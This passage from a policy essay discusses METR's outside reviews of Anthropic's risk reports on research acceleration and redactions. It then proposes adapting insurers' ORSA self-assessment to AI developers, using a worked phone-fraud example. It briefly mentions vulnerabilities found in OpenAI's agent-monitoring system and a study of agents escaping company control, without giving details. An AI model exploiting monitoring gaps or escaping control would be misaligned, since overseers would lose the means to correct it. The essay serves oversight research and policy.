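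METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself. By August this was the central question, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI assistance.

Anthropic wrote in the public text of the August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have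 been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered a great deal because the estimate was so close to the early warning threshold. The omission made the company look further from that threshold than its staff believed it might be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In both reviews, METR accepted the company's overall rating but criticised how the company had argued for it or presented it.

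METR could find the difference only because it had both versions. The review also appeared almost four months after the date it concerned, and Anthropic had released newer models by then.

### What METR saw, and what Anthropic redacted

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it made its own estimate instead of checking the company's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

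METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The public part of the evidence is an index of many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one.

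These figures do not prove that the August report was wrong, because they describe October and the report covered the period to mid-July. METR also compared the new pace with a period in which AI was already helping, whereas the policy's baseline is the pace before AI assistance. Cotra nevertheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

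Readers cannot settle this disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but also called the details commercially sensitive.

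Both reasons for the redaction can be true. If faster AI research is dangerous, explaining to competitors how to speed it up would endanger the public. The same redaction also protects Anthropic's lead. An outsider who cannot see the removed text cannot tell how much of the redaction public safety would justify.

METR could at least say where a redaction affected its conclusions. The terms of outside checks differ a good deal:

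| Check | What the outsiders saw | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Audit under the Digital Services Act | Relevant data and premises, by legal right | Can remove confidential information, but the Commission receives the full text |
| Review of the August misalignment section | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| Review of the August section on automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

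The middle row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which describes the work as relatively lightweight. METR expected better terms in future. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially.

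An evaluator can depend on a company in other ways. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check would have shown how much computing power the company uses to reduce a danger that falls mainly on others.

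### Outside reviews of other developers

Other developers have also given outsiders access, though usually to make their own assessment rather than to review the company's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger that AI agents inside the companies would escape the companies' control. METR said that, apart from exceptions it identified in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Heavy redaction is evidently avoidable, although the pilot did not cover how quickly a company's research was accelerating, which is a more valuable secret.

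METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting live systems, but METR had not verified this. An outsider who reads only the company's description of its monitoring would be unlikely to find such vulnerabilities.

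Most outside graders do not have access to companies' internal information. For its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked experts to grade seven developers, largely on published documents. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and only three of the seven reported substantive tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An index like this puts pressure on companies that publish nothing. But it partly measures openness, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would get a poor grade, and one that writes persuasively might get a better grade than it deserves.

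### What outside checks can establish

Publication, access and review serve different purposes. Anyone can find a weak argument in a published report, but METR needed access to find the difference between Anthropic's two versions. If an evaluator has access but the evidence isn't published, the public has to rely on the evaluator. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. The redactions in November made both METR and Anthropic harder to judge.

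Most of the evidence from AI developers comes from Anthropic, which invited reviewers to assess its reports. A company with more to hide could refuse such reviews, so they probably give too favourable a picture of the industry. Anthropic also wrote these reports largely under its own policy. If false statements carried a penalty, its lawyers might prefer shorter and vaguer reports.

Outsiders have been most successful with claims they could check within weeks or months, such as whether a survey counted its answers correctly, whether a monitoring system has gaps, or whether a marketplace sells unsafe toys. A claim that the risk of catastrophe is low takes much longer to check. Suppose a developer puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99% under the developer's estimate and about 90% under the true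 figure, so ten years without one would hardly reveal the tenfold error.

A catastrophe would not show whether the estimate was right either, since one can happen even if 0.1% is the correct probability. If a good assessment leads a company to fix a dangerous fault, the accident that would have proved the danger never happens. The company then looks much like one that exaggerated a danger and spent money on an unnecessary fix. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare many similar companies with and without outside review, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

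## Which parts of the insurers' assessment would suit AI developers?

Nobody appears to have proposed the ORSA as a model for AI developers, though some writers have come close. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate large AI developers as companies, as American law often does with banks and insurers, instead of regulating particular models or uses. They think AI is more like banking than medicine, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, while a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Some dangers also don't come from any one model, such as a foreign government stealing a developer's algorithms or an employee sabotaging its safety systems. An assessment of the whole company, like the ORSA, could cover both. But Ball and Ramakrishnan take no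 position on what the law should require these companies to do.

In *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk lessons from trading post*, a former bank trader borrows more directly from finance. The trader proposes that developers hold capital in proportion to the danger of their models, from 1–3% of revenue for a narrow model with formally verified outputs to 20–35% or more for a highly capable one whose reasoning nobody can check. The proposal copies banks' capital requirements rather than the insurers' self-assessment. One reader objected that people who worry about misaligned AI mainly fear extinction and lost livelihoods, not financial losses. The trader agreed that those matter more but said money is probably the only lever policymakers have.

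### A model that makes phone fraud cheaper

Suppose a developer with net assets of €50 billion sells a voice model that can hold a convincing phone conversation. Criminals posing as a bank currently pay people €2 per call. Victims lose an average of €3,000, so the calls break even only if at least one person in 1,500 falls for the scam. The voice model cuts the cost to 10 cents per call, so the criminals can profit from lists of numbers where only one person in 10,000 falls for it. They make 300 million extra calls a year and take €90 million from 30,000 more people.

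Little of this appears in the developer's accounts, because few victims can tell whose model they spoke to. The developer's lawyers estimate a 5% chance each year of a €40 million penalty, and its sales staff expect bad publicity to cost €1 million in profit, so the expected cost is €3 million a year. The criminals are also customers, and if they pay 4 cents a call, the developer earns €12 million from them.

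| | Written up as a risk to the firm | Written up as a harm caused by the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly size | €3 million | 30,000 victims, who lose €90 million |
| Evidence needed | Lawsuits, new legislation, customer surveys | Calling patterns, police and bank reports, interviews with victims |
| Rating | Minor, at 0.006% of net assets | Serious, because many victims cannot replace their savings |
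| Likely response | Stricter terms of use, more liability insurance | Identity checks on customers who call in bulk, a block on impersonating banks |
| Sign of success | Fewer claims | Fewer victims |

Identity checks that cost €10 million a year and halved the extra fraud would save the victims €45 million. The developer would save only €1.5 million in penalties and lost sales, and would lose €6 million of revenue from criminals. A manager who considered only the risk to the firm would reject the checks.

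Writing up the harm takes more work, because the staff have to understand how the criminals operate. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a similar chain for ransomware, in which AI collects the email addresses of small companies, writes the malicious software and composes convincing messages. Each step then takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. A developer could estimate its model's effect on each step and look for the step where it could most easily stop the crime.

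### The ORSA's procedure at a developer

Insurance supervisors can introduce an ORSA before they have a finished measure of solvency. The IAIS suggests that countries new to the ORSA start with its qualitative parts, such as identifying risks and deciding who is responsible for them, and add solvency projections and stress tests later. Most of the procedure could therefore work at a company whose main risks are not financial.

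| Element | At a frontier developer | Does it depend on measuring solvency? |
|---|---|---|
| Board ownership | Directors challenge and approve the assessment of harm to the public | No |
| The firm's own methods | The developer chooses its tests and justifies them | No, but insurers can compare their results with an official formula |
| Forward view | The assessment covers models the developer plans to build | Only for projections of capital |
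| Link to strategy | The board considers public harm before a major decision | No, but the board needs another limit in place of capital |
| New assessment after a significant change | A new capability or a theft prompts an update | No |
| Supervisory review | An authority questions the developer and compares it with others | No |

In the IAIS's example of board ownership, an insurer's risk managers run the process, the head of the actuarial function can validate the results, a committee challenges them, the board approves the capital targets and internal auditors review the procedure. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend a similar structure for AI developers. One person would be responsible for each risk, the board would oversee senior managers' decisions, and independent auditors would be free to challenge them. According to *How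 frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), such audits could cover controls on single models, on whole systems and on the company's governance. However, directors who approve an ORSA are protecting their company's own money, and those who approve an assessment of phone fraud might still consider only its cost to the company unless the law specifies whose losses count.

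Letting firms choose their own methods is harder to supervise in AI than in insurance, because AI has no official formula that would help a supervisor spot an odd result. Peru's first trial of the ORSA, in 2024, combined some choice of method with a common test. Each insurer calculated one scenario with the official model, could use its own model for another, and then tested the effect of interest rates one and two percentage points higher and lower. The IAIS reports that the official model made the results easier to compare. An AI supervisor could likewise have every developer measure how often its voice model impersonates a bank when asked to, and let each add its own tests. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a standard workbook for recording a developer's assumptions and the ways a system could cause harm, so that others can compare systems in detail.

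The IAIS also suggests that supervisors learn from insurers' assessments before writing capital rules, for example by seeing which risks most insurers consider largest. AI regulators, who know too little to write detailed rules, could learn from developers' assessments in the same way. They would have to add to the risks developers list, though, since companies tend to leave out harms they don't pay for.

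A forward-looking assessment would cover models that do not yet exist. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers do most of their risk modelling before the final training run, so that only the testing remains once a model is ready. Insurers already use invented disasters to assess dangers without precedent. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise under the US terrorism insurance programme in which insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes while underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and the damage.

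The mathematical reason is simple. If *N* is the number of catastrophes in a period and *Z*ᵢ the loss from each, the total loss is

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N.

An estimate of *X* based only on past accidents is likely to be too low, because it leaves out every kind of event that has not happened yet. Inventing scenarios adds some of those events, although nobody can know how many are still missing. The Atlanta exercise would need one change for AI, because each insurer reported the losses it expected to bear and a developer would have to estimate everyone's.

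The link to strategy depends most on having a limit that the board can apply. The IAIS describes an imaginary small insurer that has 180% of the capital it needs, but would have only 90% after a severe run of claims. The insurer plans to expand into new regions, and the 90% figure is a good reason for its board to buy more reinsurance first. A developer has no such ratio, but Campos and colleagues suggest pairing a measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, if the voice model persuaded more than one volunteer in 1,000 to reveal a bank code, the developer would have to block 99% of attempts to impersonate a bank before releasing it. The board could also apply this rule to a proposal to cut the staff who maintain the block.

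An insurer must reassess itself after a significant change, such as a new line of business. A developer's duty to reassess should begin when it first uses a new model internally, because the model's release, the obvious equivalent, would be too late. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* starts from the premise that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before the public gets them. The duty should also cover events such as the theft of a model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* would also let a change in a risk indicator, such as a sudden rise in fraudulent calls reported by banks, prompt a new assessment. Developers change their models so often that they would need to update the affected parts of the assessment instead of starting again each time.

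Supervisors of insurers do more than read the report. The IAIS advises them to send each insurer a letter on its strengths and weaknesses, meet its board and track its progress. Some supervisors also require insurers to mark what has changed since last year. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that supervisors in finance and the nuclear industry can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. An AI supervisor would probably want to see whatever evidence the developer's own safety team relies on, including the reasoning that models write down as they work. It would then not have to rely on the company's public summary.

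Two difficulties remain. The IAIS warns that insurers will share their worries about the future only if they don't fear punishment for it. An AI supervisor could promise not to fine a developer for an honest report, but could hardly promise to let it release a model that the report shows to be dangerous. It is also unclear who should supervise developers. Lawfare, discussing a plan for AI companies to regulate themselves under a public supervisor, finds drawbacks in every candidate. The SEC has long overseen self-regulatory bodies but lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats, and a new agency could take years to set up. New York has avoided some of this delay by putting its AI office in the department that already supervises insurers, though insurance examiners would still have to learn about AI.

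### Money as the common unit

Every risk in an ORSA eventually affects the insurer's own funds, so the insurer can compare a flood with a fall in the bond market. The harms an AI developer causes are much harder to compare. Ziosi and colleagues list economic damage, deaths, loss of public trust and violations of people's rights, and doubt that one scale can represent them all. Even for financial losses, the amount can mislead, because taking €90 million from 30,000 pensioners does far more damage to people's lives than taking it from one large bank.

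Koessler and colleagues nevertheless give a good reason to use common units where possible. If a developer measures both cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths, it can set the same limit for each and spend its safety budget where it saves the most lives. Without a common unit, it might accept far more danger from one than from the other without noticing. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of about 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which they could do because all three hurt people in ways a regulator can count. A developer could similarly add up deaths across different hazards, and report victims of fraud and violations of rights separately.

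### Capital as the remedy

Extra capital makes an insurer's policyholders safer, but it would not prevent fraudulent calls made with the voice developer's model. Capital cannot compensate people who have died, and it would compensate fraud victims only if they could prove that this developer's model was used to deceive them.

Holding capital gives owners more to lose and so more reason to prevent accidents, but the effect is small for the largest harms. A developer with €20 billion in revenue that had to set aside 35% of it would hold €7 billion, which is 1.4% of a €500 billion catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, whose buyers normally lose their money if a specified disaster happens and receive high interest in return. An independent index would rate each developer's safety practices, and developers with worse ratings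 would pay more interest every year, even before anyone was harmed.

This is a better incentive than a fixed reserve, but it works only if the index measures safety well. A developer with a profitable enough model might also simply pay the higher interest. A supervisor who finds a serious danger to the public needs other powers, such as the power to order stronger safeguards, delay a release or withdraw a model.

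### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

In a typical example from the IAIS, an insurer's board sets its tolerance by promising to avoid any activity that would endanger the company's "long-term value". If the voice developer's board adopted the same statement, it could let the fraud continue, because €3 million a year does not threaten a company worth €50 billion.

An insurer's board sets its risk tolerance on top of the legal 1-in-200 standard, but neither the American AI laws nor the EU's Code of Practice sets an equivalent limit on danger to the public. A law that copied only the board's part of the ORSA would therefore lack such a limit.

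Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits on risks that other people bear. Those people cannot protect themselves by choosing products carefully, but they can at least vote for the government that appoints a regulator. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* contrasts frontier AI with ordinary product testing, where the buyers are usually the people at risk and so want safe products. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on others who never agreed to it, such as a pensioner who answers a call made with a voice model.

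Campos and colleagues agree that, in principle, regulators should make the decision through democratic procedures. In American aviation, for instance, the government rather than the manufacturers decided that a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

Public limits can also reflect the size of a disaster in a way that a firm's finances do not. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch rule for nuclear plants that limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × *n* people to 10⁻⁵/*n*². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000, so the permitted probability is 10,000 times lower when the death toll is 100 times higher. A developer that considered only its own losses would have no reason to tighten the limit for larger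 disasters once those losses reached their ceiling.

There are serious objections to letting regulators decide. Regulators know less than developers about what a model can do, although they know more about terrorists and criminals. They also disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator would therefore have no standard figure to copy, and would have to weigh the benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

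A strict limit would also tempt developers to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggested dividing an estimate into steps and giving each to a different assessor. For phone fraud, one assessor could estimate the number of extra calls, another the share that succeed and another the average loss, so that nobody could easily skew the final figure. They also recommended that limits inform decisions but not settle them automatically, because estimates of AI risk were unreliable in 2024.

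An authority should probably set the limit on risk and let the developer, which knows its own systems best, work out how to stay below it. Until an authority does so, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own risk tolerance, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Developers already accept some level of risk whenever they choose their safeguards, but outsiders usually cannot tell what that level is.

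### Why a developer's own finances still matter

An assessment of public harm should still cover the developer's finances, because a company may become more dangerous as it runs out of money. Suppose a developer spends €1 billion a month more than it earns and has enough cash for six months. It could save money by postponing a security upgrade and earn money by releasing a model before its tests are complete. The financial benefit would be immediate, while any damage might come after the next round of investment or not at all. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that start-ups that are using up their capital face strong pressure to put new capabilities before safety.

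The best evidence comes from other industries. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, especially at smaller airlines. Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) found that workers' injury rates rose with a company's debt and after a fall in its cash flow, and declined when cash flow improved. Neither study concerned AI, and a plane crash or an injured worker costs a company far more directly than phone fraud does. If companies economise on safety even when accidents cost them directly, they could well do so when the harm falls on strangers.

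When an insurer fails, the main task is to pay its policyholders or move them to another company. An AI developer that fails presents a different problem because it leaves behind its model weights, the files of numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder while the staff who guarded them were looking for other jobs.

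The developer's assessment should therefore include a plan for closing down that specifies who controls the weights, who may buy them, who would delete them if no suitable buyer appeared, and who pays for security in the meantime. If guarding the weights cost €4 million a month and a sale could take 18 months, the developer would need €72 million that its other creditors could not claim. Capital is the right remedy for this risk because money can pay for guards and secure computers. A reverse stress test would help the developer identify events that could leave it unable to pay for this security.

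Developers could misuse this argument. The voice developer might claim that it needs its €12 million from criminals to pay for safety research, and other developers could defend any risky product in the same way. The assessment should therefore treat financial trouble as a possible cause of harm to the public, without treating the company's survival as a goal in itself. If a developer can close without endangering anyone, its failure is a matter for its shareholders and creditors.

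### One assessment or two?

A single assessment would make it easier to see how financial and public risks affect each other. The same staff could trace how a cash shortage might weaken security, which could lead to the theft of a model and then a wave of fraud. But if the company scored every risk on one financial scale, the fraud would rank below the loss of a customer worth €5 million a year, and the board might never discuss it.

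Two separate assessments avoid this by measuring harm to the public on its own scale, much as double materiality and ISO's paired risk and impact assessments do. But separate teams may collect the same facts twice and miss the connections between them. The board would probably also pay more attention to the finance team's report, because only that report affects the share price.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, suggest a compromise. Under Principle 17, companies should assess how they affect human rights, act on what they find, track the results and explain what they have done. They should consider both the harm they cause and harm directly linked to their products through their business relationships. The official commentary allows companies to do this work within their ordinary risk management systems, provided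 that they cover risks to the people affected as well as material risks to the company.

A developer could follow this principle by running one process with two ratings. Its staff would investigate the phone fraud once and record it as a minor risk to the firm and a serious harm to the public. Neither rating could offset the other, and a serious rating on either scale would oblige the board to respond. An AI law would need to cover more than Principle 17 does, because it is debatable whether every fraud violates someone's human rights. It would also have to make the duty binding, since the Guiding Principles are not binding.

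The results should probably still go into two documents. A developer, like an insurer, would have good reason to share its cash position and closure plan only with its supervisor. The people who might receive the fraudulent calls have a stronger claim to see the assessment of harm, apart from details that would help criminals.
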